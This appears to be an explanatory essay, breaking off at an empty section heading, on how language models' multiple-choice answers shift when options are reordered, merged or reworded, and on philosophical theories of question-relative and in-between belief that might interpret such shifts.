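# Framing, answer options and question partitions in language model answers

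## How a language model answers a question, and what can change around it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. Researchers ask them questions to measure their knowledge, the opinions they express and their confidence. As in surveys of people, the answer can change with the form of the question even when the subject stays the same. Reordering the options, adding an option or replacing a word with a synonym can be enough.

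A tester might show a model a photograph of a guitar and a dog, ask where the guitar is relative to the dog, and offer the options "upper left", "center" and "bottom right". The tester could also reword the question, reorder the options, merge two of them into "upper left or bottom right", add "unsure" as a fourth, or remove the options and let the model answer in its own words. The guitar's position is the same in every version. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested two of these versions on d3-lite, a small model that takes an image and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. With three separate options, d3-lite gave 0.98 to "upper left", which is correct. When they merged "upper left" and "bottom right", the model gave the merged option 0.31 and chose "center". The merged option is true whenever "upper left" is true, so it cannot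 be less probable than "upper left".

To judge whether those numbers show that a model has or lacks a belief, it helps to know how models produce answers and whether the question is the same with both lists.

### Next-token probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

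p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. Engineers call the drawing "sampling".

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose that at T = 1 the token "A" has probability 0.8 and "B" has 0.2, which gives odds of four to one. Lowering T to 0.5 squares those odds to sixteen to one, so "A" comes up 94% of the time. Raising T to 2 instead takes the square root of the original odds, giving two to one, so "A" comes up 67% of the time. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1.

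Testers have often set the temperature to zero in the hope of repeatable answers, but they can no longer do so on several leading models. Claude Opus 5 does not accept the setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), and the public interface to GPT-6 Astra fixes it at 1, according to *AI4Fire* (2026), an evaluation of models on wildfire tasks. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting, but it has no effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models on an economics exam, two runs of one prompt at a nominal temperature of zero reached the same correct answer, but their derivations differed token by token and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. A single reply is therefore one draw from a distribution, and two replies can differ by chance alone.

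### The readout

A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into an answer. The readout that takes the least computation uses option letters. The tester labels the options A, B and C, asks for a letter, and reads the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. The most probable letter counts as the answer. To measure confidence as well, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) divides the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the valid letters. If "A" has probability 0.45, "B" has 0.15, and words such as "The" share the remaining 0.40, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

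Rescaling hides the 0.40, which may matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) handles this more carefully. It asked models, in German, whether a human or an AI had written a text, and took the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words, averaged over both orders of the options. It excluded from its statistical comparisons any condition in which the two words together held less than 30% of the model's probability.

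The first token of a reply can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C. Such mismatches were common in the small chat models of 2023 and early 2024. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token choice disagreed with its written answer on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy was 41.0% by the written answer and 34.9% by the first token. The effect on scores varied considerably between models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), reading the written answer instead of the first token raised Gemma-7b's score from 30.2 to 50.8 but hardly changed Mistral-7b's.

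A tester can also measure a model's answer without using option letters. The method in *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) scores the full wording of each option by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that a long option is not penalized merely for having more tokens. The tester can instead read the written reply and note which option it supports, or ask the model to state a probability. Earlier work reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that stated probabilities mostly fall between 80% and 100%, and that reasoning models seldom give middling values. One remedy is to request several candidate answers with a probability for each, as in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025).

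Reasoning models complicate all of this. Such a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and by the time it reaches the answer those steps are part of the text that it continues. Write x for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. A probability read off at the end is P(a | x, r), the probability of the answer after that particular reasoning. The probability of the answer to the question as such is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

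P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A model can therefore give its final answer a probability of 0.99 in every run and still give different answers in different runs. The probability of the reply's first token can't be used instead, because that token is usually part of the reasoning.

The same model, given the same facts about the same shoppers, can rank them quite differently depending on how the tester reads out its answer. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, tested this on models that predict whether a shopper will act on an offer, for instance by redeeming a coupon. They read the probability of "YES" directly, read it again after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning, and also asked the model for a likelihood from 0 to 100. They scored each readout by the chance that it would rank a randomly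 chosen shopper who acted above one who did not, where 0.5 is guesswork. One model, which they had trained to write reasons before deciding, scored 0.721 on grocery coupons with the direct readout and 0.584 after its own reasoning. The direct readout did better in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was a model with no training on the task, which did slightly better after reasoning.

Token probabilities are becoming less available for the strongest commercial models. Hsiao (2026) found in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never exposed them for Claude, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Outsiders who study these models must mostly work from written answers and stated probabilities. Evidence about token probabilities comes largely from models with downloadable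 weights and may not apply to the commercial ones.

### Questions as partitions

To decide whether two lists of options pose the same question, we need a theory of what questions mean. The most convenient one comes from Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), who in *Partitioning Logical Space* treat a question as a partition of the set of all the ways the world might be. A partition divides a set into non-empty cells that don't overlap and that together cover the whole set. Each cell is one complete answer, so a yes/no question has two cells.

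The guitar question has three answers, provided that the guitar is in one of the three places. The question presupposes that it is, and most multiple-choice questions have a presupposition of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Someone who replies "in none of them" corrects the question, and most theorists do not count a correction as a direct answer.

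Suppose a model gives "upper left" a probability of 0.6, "center" 0.3 and "bottom right" 0.1. The question "Is the guitar at the center, or is it at the upper left or bottom right?" is coarser because it combines two of the three cells into one. Consistent probabilities for its two cells are 0.3 and 0.7. A finer question might divide "upper left" into "upper left and touching the dog" and "upper left and clear of the dog". Consistency doesn't determine the probability of each part, but the two must add up to 0.6. An answer to the finer question also answers the coarser ones, but the reverse doesn't always hold. For example, "upper left or bottom right" only partially answers the question with three cells.

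On this theory, logically equivalent wordings express the same question. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, point out that equivalence also depends on what the participants already take for granted. If everyone knows that exactly the invited guests are going to the party, "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" are equivalent.

The theory counts too many questions as the same, as earlier critics pointed out. It treats "What is 16 plus 2?" and "What is 3 times 6?" as one question because the answer to both is 18 in every possible world, but nobody would call one a paraphrase of the other. Two questions are paraphrases only if a competent reader can see that they are equivalent without working anything out.

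Groenendijk and Stokhof also point out that "Who of John, Bill, and Mary will go to the party?" and the same question with "will not go" have identical partitions, yet the short answer "John and Mary" means opposite things in reply to the two. Similarly, the letter "B" can refer to a different option after the options are reordered. Testers who compare answers across wordings or orderings therefore have to match them by content.

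### Which changes touch the partition

The ways of altering a question fall into groups, each with a rule that consistent probabilities would follow. Noh and colleagues measure how far a model departs from the rules for merged and dropped options.

| Change | Effect on the partition | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder or relabel the options, or paraphrase truly | None | Every answer keeps its probability |
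| Merge options | Coarser | The merged option gets the sum of its members |
| Split an option | Finer | The parts sum to the old option |
| Drop a live option | Fewer possibilities open | The remaining options keep their ratios |
| Add a live option | More possibilities open | No fixed probabilities in general |
| Reword from gains to losses | Disputed | Depends on the dispute |

An option is live if the model gives it some real probability. Dropping a live option, unlike merging it with another, rules out possibilities. Groenendijk and Stokhof describe this as restricting a question to the possibilities that one's information leaves open. If the tester drops "bottom right", the model's 0.6 and 0.3 for the other two options should become 0.67 and 0.33. If the tester drops "upper left" instead, the other two should become 0.75 and 0.25. A model that had been nearly certain of "upper left"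 would then have strong reason to reject the question's presupposition that one of the remaining options is correct.

The "unsure" option describes the answerer rather than the guitar's location, so it is compatible with all three locations and is not a fourth cell in the table. A model that moves from "upper left" to "unsure" may not have changed its estimate of where the guitar is; it may just have had no way to decline before. With free text, the model sets how specific the answer is, and the tester has to decide which cell, if any, a reply such as "on the wall behind the dog" belongs in.

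Some changes leave the question itself the same. A company that uses a model to judge thousands of comments may put many into one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company* (2026), five models decided whether texts were harmful or how to grade answers. Reshuffling which items shared a prompt changed 11–22% of their decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the answer keys changed at most 8.4%. Each item's partition stayed the same throughout.

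Whether gain and loss wordings are equivalent is disputed. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. If both figures are exact, the two sentences describe the same possibilities, and a patient who consents after one and refuses after the other has made a mistake. But a listener may hear "90 survive" as "at least 90 survive", which allows for fewer than 10 deaths, and may also take the surgeon's choice of words as a hint about whether the figure is good or bad. Then the two messages differ, and a patient may reasonably respond to them differently. Equivalence depends on the exact sentences, so a tester has to argue for it case by case.

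A shift in a model's answer may have one of three explanations. The model's beliefs may be relative to questions, so that it believes something as an answer to one question but lacks that belief when considering another. It may have mixed dispositions, some typical of the belief and others at odds with it, so that neither "it believes this" nor "it does not" is quite right. Or the shift may be noise in the output, which has no stable relation to the question and averages out over enough repeats and rewordings. The partition matters most for the first explanation. Merging "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option gives some reason to think the model is answering a different question, while reordering the same three options gives none.

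## Two accounts of belief that allow answers to vary

A model that changes its answer when the options are merged may be answering a different question, or it may never have had a settled belief. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what a belief is. At any one time, people are not thinking about most of their beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people believe that they have heads without having to reflect on it. Philosophers therefore identify such beliefs largely by what a person would say and do in a range of situations.

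Many theories assume that a single body of information guides all of that behaviour. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes beliefs in these theories as "always on", meaning that a belief that explains one of a person's deliberate actions must be at work in all the others. On this view, someone who answers "upper left" to one list of options and "center" to another must have failed at least once to say what they believe. Two accounts relax this assumption. One makes beliefs relative to questions, and the other allows a believer's dispositions to be mixed.

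### Logical omniscience and Yalcin's definition

The usual formal model of belief comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka (1962). It represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds compatible with all of them. The person believes a proposition p if p is true in every world in the set. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so anyone who believes p also believes q. The model therefore implies that people believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs, along with every truth of mathematics. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) illustrates how unrealistic this implication is with a scrambled Rubik's cube, which is still a puzzle even though all the information needed to solve it is in plain view.

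Seth Yalcin proposed in 2018 that belief is relative to a question. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, a seminar handout, gives the definition as a formula. Let Q be the question in play, understood as a partition, and let B(Q) be the set of cells of Q that the believer leaves open. Then

S believes p relative to Q if and only if p is true at every world in every cell in B(Q).

For the guitar question, B(Q) might contain only "upper left". If it contains both "upper left" and "center", the believer holds only that the guitar is not at the bottom right. B(Q) can also be undefined, in which case the believer has no view on that question.

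A case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker illustrates the definition. An absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. On the Hintikka model, the detective believes that the chauffeur is innocent, because the butler's being the culprit entails it. On Yalcin's account, the detective has settled whether the butler did it, but not the finer question with the cells "butler", "chauffeur" and "neither". The chauffeur's innocence is implicit in what the detective believes, but it isn't available, because the question the detective has settled has no separate cell for the chauffeur. For Yalcin, deductive reasoning is mostly a matter of moving to a finer question in which both the premises and the conclusion can be expressed.

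Mandelkern doubts that cases like this need such a complex theory. Yalcin's motivations all concern awareness, and a simpler rule would handle them: a person neither believes nor disbelieves p while unaware of the question. But another of Stalnaker's cases is harder for the simpler rule to explain. King William believes that he will not fight a war with France. Some people think it is false, not merely undefined, that he believes he will not fight a nuclear war with France. Yalcin can agree with them, since William may have ruled out "war" as an answer to one question while leaving both answers open on the question whether there will be a nuclear war.

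The definition doesn't connect B(Q) for one question with B(Q′) for another. A believer can settle the three-cell guitar question on "upper left" and, at the same moment, settle the coarser question "center, or one of the other two?" on "center". These answers obviously can't both be true, yet the definition counts them as a legitimate pair of beliefs. A bare question-relative view therefore allows any combination of answers, so long as each belongs to a different partition. It could describe almost any pattern of answers from a language model, so it explains very little without further constraints. Holguín's constraints tie a believer's answers to probabilities, and Hoek's tie them to one another.

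### Thinking as guessing

According to Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, someone who thinks that it will rain is making a guess, with "it will rain" as their answer to whatever question they are considering. The paper is about thinking, but Holguín finds strong reasons to suppose that thinking and believing are the same thing. It is hard to make sense of someone who thinks it's raining but wouldn't say they believe it.

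Guesses need little evidence. If one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each, it is reasonable to think that the person with 48 will win, even though the chance is below one half, and equally reasonable to have no opinion. Under Holguín's rule, a rational guess may not include one complete answer while leaving out another that is at least as probable. Suppose horses A, B, C and D have chances of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 of winning a race. One may think that A will win, or only that A or B will, or only that D won't, but not that B or C will, because that leaves out A, which is more probable than either.

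The rule compares the answers to a given question, so changing the question can change the best guess even if no probabilities change. Holguín imagines a hunt for James Bond, who has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. Bond's pursuers can properly say that they think he's in London if asked which city he is in, but they would more naturally say Germany if asked which country, because the three German cities add up to 60%.

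Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, formalises this idea with a threshold t that sets how cautious a believer is. The believer accepts the most specific answer that is more than t times as probable as its best rival of the same specificity. Suppose someone draws a marble at random from an urn holding 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. With t = 1 and the question "What colour is it?", the believer accepts "blue", since 0.45 exceeds 0.30. With the question "Is it blue or not?", the same believer accepts "not blue", since 0.55 exceeds 0.45. A more cautious believer with t = 1.5 can't accept "blue" on the four-colour question, because 0.45 does not exceed 1.5 × 0.30. This believer instead accepts the next most specific answer, "blue or green", because its probability of 0.75 exceeds 1.5 times the 0.45 of its best rival, "green or red". On the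 question whether the marble is blue, the cautious believer has no view.

So a model may be coherent even if its preferred option changes when other options are merged. To tell whether the change is incoherent, testers need the probabilities, or estimates of them from repeated answers. The guitar case from the previous section is incoherent because, with "upper left" at 0.98, "center" could not be the best guess from either list.

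There are two reasons for caution about the guessing view as a theory of belief. Mandelkern suggests that the judgements about lotteries may reflect a common mistake about probability rather than the nature of belief. Holguín concedes that speakers mostly do not notice the question-relativity he attributes to them. Someone who replied "London" and then, a moment later, "Germany" would sound as if they thought London was in Germany. He responds that people also fail to notice other shifts of this kind. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, but it can be true if English is the only language Ann now speaks and she could learn Finnish.

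The guessing view also leaves out questions that seem to change the probabilities, by making it easier or harder to find what one already knows. Jovićević restricts the formal theory to the effects of regrouping, with the probabilities held fixed.

### Hoek's web of questions

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers need some time to find the answer, "dreamt", which is odd because anyone who can spell the word already has the information.

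Hoek illustrates the puzzle with a story in which a sphinx offers a traveller named Tom a fortune for a word ending in "mt". Tom gives up, then writes home that night that he "never dreamt" sphinxes were real. On the traditional view, a belief is a general disposition to act on a piece of information. If Tom believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt", he should have answered the sphinx, but if he doesn't, it's hard to explain how he spelled the word in his letter. Hoek's solution is that Tom faces different questions when he meets the sphinx and when he writes the letter, and has an answer to only the second.

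Hoek makes this precise by using payoffs to identify the question a choice raises. A choice raises the question Q if each available option has a constant payoff within each cell of Q. When Tom writes the letter, the success of each spelling depends only on how "dreamt" is spelled, so the cells are the word's possible spellings, and Tom has a view about which is correct. When he faces the sphinx, the success of each reply depends on which English words end in "mt", so the cells are the possible lists of such words, and he has no view about which list is correct.

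Option a beats option b given the answer A if a has a higher payoff than b in every world where A is true. Someone who believes A as an answer to Q is disposed to avoid options that are beaten given A whenever the choice raises Q, but not necessarily in other choices. Hoek adds the converse, that someone who has all the dispositions that go with such a belief, and has them because of what they believe, has the belief.

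These principles have a consequence that Yalcin's definition lacks. Believers of this kind, whom Hoek calls inquisitive agents, "do believe every part of what they believe", though they need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In Hoek's technical sense, an answer B to a question R is part of an answer A to a question Q if A entails B and R is either coarser than Q or the same question. For example, "it is July" is part of "it is 5 July" because the month question is coarser than the date question. A part may be a partial answer that leaves several cells open.

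To prove this, suppose someone believes A as an answer to Q, and R is coarser than Q. Any choice that raises R also raises Q, since payoffs that are constant within each cell of R are also constant within the smaller cells of Q inside it. Any option that is beaten given B is also beaten given A, because B is true in every world where A is true. So the believer avoids every option that someone who believed B would avoid. By the converse principle, the believer believes B.

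The second requirement is that if someone has views on both Q and the coarser question R, the view on R must be included in the view on Q. Together, the two requirements mean that the view on R rules out exactly those answers to R that the view on Q rules out. In Hoek's example, Abby believes that Rio and São Paulo are the two biggest cities in Brazil but has no idea which is bigger. The only belief she can have about which city is the biggest is that it's Rio or São Paulo. She can't believe that it's Salvador, which contradicts her other view, or that it's São Paulo, because her other view leaves Rio open. She also can't merely believe that it isn't Salvador, because her other view rules out every other city except Rio and São Paulo as well.

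Hoek's rule thus forbids the guitar combination that Yalcin's definition allowed. It also forbids answering "London" to the city question and "Germany" to the country question, if both answers are beliefs in Hoek's sense. But Hoek and Holguín may be describing different attitudes here, since beliefs in Hoek's sense rule out possibilities for the purpose of action and guesses in Holguín's sense do not. For example, a lottery player who thinks that a ticket will lose would still be foolish to sell it for a penny.

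Two questions can constrain each other even if neither is coarser than the other. Hoek counts the capitals of Turkey and Russia as part of both the question of Europe's capitals and the question of Asia's, so nobody can believe that Turkey's capital is Istanbul when answering the first and Ankara when answering the second. Longer chains of overlapping questions connect views that have nothing directly in common, which is why Hoek speaks of a web. Someone with a view on every question would be logically omniscient, like the believer in the Hintikka model.

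Most people's webs have gaps. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick reported an experiment in which one group of students at the University of Arizona estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan, the state that contains Detroit. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. The experiment compared groups, so it doesn't show that any one student held both figures, but Hoek uses it to imagine a student, Mandy, whose estimates conflict. She guesses 150 for Michigan, then hears the word "Detroit" and corrects herself, because she already knew that Detroit had over 200. Neither number determines the other, so neither question is coarser, and Hoek's rules permit her to hold the Detroit belief without drawing the conclusion about Michigan. When she reasons it out, she forms a view on the combined question of how many murders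 there were in each. She learns no new fact about the world, but she now uses what she knows about Detroit in choices that depend on Michigan, which Hoek considers the practical use of deduction.

### Objections to the web

Hoek's rules may still demand too much. The main counterexample in *Idle Questions*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, is a man called Chip who has memorised the three-digit security code on his bank card, 107. Whether the code is prime is a coarser question than what the code is, because each possible code settles it. So if Chip believes that the code is 107 in answer to "What is the code?", the rules require him to believe that it is prime, that it is the 28th prime, and every other arithmetical fact about it. The problem of logical omniscience comes back, here for an ordinary belief in answer to an ordinary question.

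The requirement on conjunctions causes trouble for one of Hoek's own examples. Juliet finds a smudged note and can read only the last digits of a phone number, 6300. She recognises them as Romeo's and sets out to see him. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. Hoek wanted to say that she has answered one question and not another. But she evidently believes that Romeo's number begins with 212-529, which partially answers "What is Romeo's number?". She also believes that it ends in 6300, which answers a coarser question. Hoek's rule requires her to combine these beliefs, so she would know the whole number. Kipper and colleagues note that a similar problem affects Tom. He must have some view about which words end in "mt", if only that "prompt" isn't one of them, and the rule then requires him to combine that view with his knowledge of how to spell "dreamt".

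Because Hoek and Yalcin rely on the partition theory, they also count too many questions as the same. On that theory, "Is the code a three-digit prime?" and "Is the code among 101, 103, 107 and so on?", with the list completed, are one question, so Chip can't believe "yes" to one without believing "yes" to the other.

A defender can answer that Chip does believe the code is prime, and merely fails to believe that the sentence "the code is prime" is true. Kipper and colleagues reply that this is implausible for someone who understands the sentence, and that defenders of the Hintikka model could say the same, which would make the appeal to questions unnecessary. A defender can instead add impossible worlds, in which the code is 107 and not prime. But if there are worlds where it is 5 July and not July, the month question is no longer coarser than the date question, and Hoek's rules never apply.

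The remaining option is to drop the rules, which returns us to the bare view that any set of question-answer pairs counts as a belief state and that learning one thing need not affect anything else. Hoek cannot drop the rule about parts, because it follows from his principles about action. He could more easily drop the rule about conjunctions. Kipper and colleagues observe that his proof of that rule assumes that a person who would choose an option on its own would still choose it as part of a larger package of choices. A defender who rejects this assumption can give up the rule and accommodate Juliet's case, but Hoek relies on the same rule to explain what Mandy gains by reasoning.

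A defender might also deal with Chip's case by limiting the rule about parts to coarser questions whose answers the believer can read off without calculation. But Hoek defines which question a choice raises only in terms of payoffs, and the definition would now have to include what the chooser can recognise. The issue matters less for tests on language models. When a tester merges "upper left" and "bottom right" into "upper left or bottom right", the connection is clear from the wording and needs no arithmetic. Hoek's rule is most plausible in such cases, whether or not it holds for prime numbers.

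The last objection is that Juliet's ability to act on what she knows might vary even when the question stays the same. She might remember the number if someone asked her for it but not when she went to dial it, or remember it on most days but not in a panic or with loud music playing. Kipper and colleagues add that people's choices sometimes vary with the phrasing of a question and the order of its options. They suggest that belief depends on circumstances in general, including the question. A match is disposed to light when struck, but only where there is oxygen, and Juliet's disposition to act on what she knows may likewise need normal conditions. They present this as a sketch and do not say which conditions are normal.

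### Access tables

Elga and Rayo work out a similar idea in more detail. They describe a mind with a table. Each row pairs a situation in which the person has to choose or answer with the information the person can immediately use then. In one of their examples, Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. He can give the apartment number at once when he is given her name, but when he is given the number, he groans and says that he knows this one, without being able to name her immediately.

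| Situation | Information that Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Hears a name, must give the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Hears an apartment, must give the name | Nothing relevant |

The same account applies to the "mt" puzzle. Solving it makes the solver's old information usable for a new purpose, without adding to that information. Similarly, a reverse phone book contains the same information as an ordinary one, but its entries are sorted by number, so someone who has only a number can look up the name.

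Access tables belong to a family of views that philosophers call fragmentation, on which a mind holds several bodies of information, each available for some tasks and not for others. Egan describes a friend at graduate school who was watching a film when the power failed. Unable to watch the rest, the friend went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. If asked, the friend would have said that a computer needs electricity. But the friend went upstairs deliberately, so beliefs should explain the trip, and the obvious explanation is that the friend believed the computer would work. The bodies of information can also conflict. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

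Elga and Rayo differ from Hoek in what they allow as a row of an access table. In Hoek's account, the rows would be questions, and the content of a belief determines when it guides action. Elga and Rayo allow any kind of situation, including different ways of acting on the same question. For example, a patient with brain damage couldn't report the angle of a slot, or turn a card to match it, but could still post the card through the slot without error. Similarly, every competent cyclist typically begins a right turn by steering left, but most will say they steer right. An access table can easily represent these cases, but they are awkward for Hoek because the question seems to be the same and only the manner of answering differs.

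Hoek objects that this allows too much flexibility. If beliefs guided action only when some separate condition held, nobody could predict behaviour from beliefs or infer beliefs from behaviour. We explain why Mary eats beans every day by saying that she thinks they keep her healthy. If you see someone calmly drinking tea, you may conclude that they don't believe it's poisoned. Elga and Rayo recognise the danger that a table with too many rows would merely list what a person does, a complaint that Aaron Norby and others have made against fragmentation. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows should be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the table reasonably systematic.

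The standard takes judgement to apply, but it can rule out some tables. Suppose a language model's answers change with one wording, and the tester adds a row for that wording. The row is justified if it also predicts the model's answers to other questions in the same wording. If every question needs its own row, the table adds nothing to the transcript.

### In-between belief

Elga and Rayo borrow a test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel to decide when someone with a patchy access table believes something. On this test, we may ascribe a belief to a person if their table predicts enough of the dispositions that ordinary people regard as typical of that belief. Elga and Rayo reject the view that having the information in any one row is enough.

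In *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief*, Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is just to be disposed to act and react as a believer of it typically would. He calls this typical pattern a stereotype, and it has behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (consciously experienced) parts. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, conclude that they needn't go to the shop, and feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, so a host who wants to save the beer for later and denies having any still counts as believing it's there.

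People match the stereotype for a belief to varying degrees. Someone who matches most of it has the belief and someone who matches almost none of it doesn't, but in the middle there may be no correct yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between" believing. His best-known example is a woman who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and often that the races are equally intelligent, but whose unguarded reactions are systematically racist. When she helps to hire an office manager, the black applicants won't strike her as the brightest even if they are. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have said what she would say, do, infer and feel, there is no further fact about whether she believes the races are equally intelligent.

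Some philosophers would settle her case by giving priority to speech and conscious judgement, so that she believes what she says and fails to live up to it. Marley-Payne argues against that view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. This view would be particularly unhelpful for language models, because a model does nearly everything by producing text, and in some of the puzzling cases it produces conflicting text.

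Describing the woman as simply unsure, with a degree of belief of perhaps 0.5, is inadequate. Elga and Rayo, drawing on Schwitzgebel, explain why with a case that is easier to measure. A witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but, with a sketch artist, confidently produces a fat, beardless face. Someone unsure about the beard would hesitate on both occasions. An access table distinguishes this witness from a second one who might pick beardless men from the line-ups and produce bearded sketches. Saying that the witness "believes both" would describe the two equally well, even though they would behave in opposite ways.

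A full description of their dispositions does too. Egan wonders how different in-between belief is from fragmentation, since filling in the details of either raises many of the same questions. The two seem to differ mainly in purpose. An access table records which information is available and when. Schwitzgebel's account concerns whether the resulting pattern counts as belief, and it doesn't require that the pattern come from stored information.

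Hoek lists Schwitzgebel among the theorists who treat belief as a general disposition to act, and he thinks they all face the puzzle about Tom and the sphinx. Schwitzgebel can truthfully reply that Tom has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. But this reply doesn't explain why Tom fails with the sphinx and succeeds with the letter, which Hoek does explain.

The more general complaint is that a stereotype doesn't explain behaviour. If believing that there's beer in the fridge consists partly in being disposed to say so, then citing the belief tells us little about why someone says so. A critic will want an inner state that causes the person both to say there's beer in the fridge and to walk there. Kipper and colleagues, who defend their own dispositional account, point out that we find it useful to explain why a vase broke by its fragility. The critic can answer that fragility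 is only a placeholder for facts about the vase's structure. I think this answer has some force for language models, since researchers can examine their internal states, though what would count as a belief inside a network is a separate problem.

The account has two further gaps when applied to a language model. First, the stereotype includes feelings such as surprise, and nobody knows whether a model has any. A model without them might fall short of full belief even if its answers never varied, so only the behavioural and cognitive parts of the stereotype can help to interpret a shift in answers. Second, the stereotype depends on what ordinary people regard as typical of a believer, and they have had little time to form expectations about models. It is unclear, for instance, whether a model that plays a character on request resembles the host who hides the beer.

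### Rewording, merging and acting

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model which of three releases of a library contains a certain bug, and the model answers "release 3". The programmer could reword the question, merge two of the options, or tell the model to install one of the releases.

| Account | True paraphrase | Two options merged | From saying to acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcin's bare definition | Same answer | Any answer | No prediction |
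| Holguín | Same range of rational guesses | Best guess follows the summed probabilities | Action follows the probabilities, not the guess |
| Hoek | Same answer | The cell that contains the old answer | Same answer guides the act if the question is the same |
| Elga and Rayo | Can differ, if the wordings need separate rows | Can differ | Can differ |
| Schwitzgebel | A stable change counts against full belief | A stable conflict counts against full belief | A stable conflict counts against full belief |

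A true paraphrase does not change the partition, so neither Yalcin nor Hoek can explain a persistent shift in answers by saying that the model has different beliefs about different questions. They could say that the new wording raised a different question, but a tester would need separate evidence of that. Access tables can accommodate the shift, provided the wording has similar effects elsewhere.

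Merging options separates the accounts more sharply. Suppose the model has answered "release 3", and the programmer then merges releases 1 and 3 and asks "Is it release 2, or one of the other two?" Hoek's rule requires "one of the other two". A best guess gives the same answer, because the merged option is at least as probable as release 3 alone. Only the bare definition lets the model believe "release 2". If the programmer merges releases 1 and 2 instead, a guesser may switch. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 for the three releases, release 3 is the best guess among three options, but "release 1 or 2" is the best guess among two, by 0.60 to 0.40. Hoek's rule forbids that switch if "release 3" was a belief that ruled the others out. A tester can therefore learn more by merging both ways. A switch that occurs only when the other two releases are merged looks like guessing, while a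 switch away from an option that includes the model's original choice fits neither Hoek's rule nor best guessing.

Before considering the move to action, the programmer has to work out the payoffs. If all that matters is avoiding the bug, choosing a release raises the same question the model has already answered. Installing release 3 is then worse than installing release 1 in every world where the answer is true, and a model that believed its answer in Hoek's sense would not do it. If release 3 is also the only one that runs on the programmer's machine, the payoffs depend on more than the location of the bug, and installing it may be sensible. Hoek himself overlooks this kind of dependence when he describes Juliet, reading the note, as facing the question of whose number ends in 6300. Kipper and colleagues point out that her payoffs depend on whether it was Romeo who called.

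Suppose the payoffs do match, and the model names release 3 every time someone asks where the bug is but installs release 3 every time it has the choice. If it had a middling degree of belief that the bug is in release 3, we would expect it to hedge some of its answers or vary its installations. If it does neither, its case is like that of the witness with the line-up and the sketch. An access table can record which information the model uses for each task, and Schwitzgebel's description, that the model neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that the bug is in release 3, fits better than saying simply that it does or doesn't believe this.

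## Noise, and the tests that separate it from a stable pattern

Suppose a coding model answers that a bug is in release 3, but answers release 2 after a small change to the prompt. Before asking what the model believes, a tester has to find out whether the new prompt made any difference. The model might have given the second answer to the first prompt on another try or another machine. The new prompt might have made the answers more varied without shifting them in a consistent direction. Or the model might have given the same answer in two forms, only one of which the scoring program recognised.

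### Random sampling

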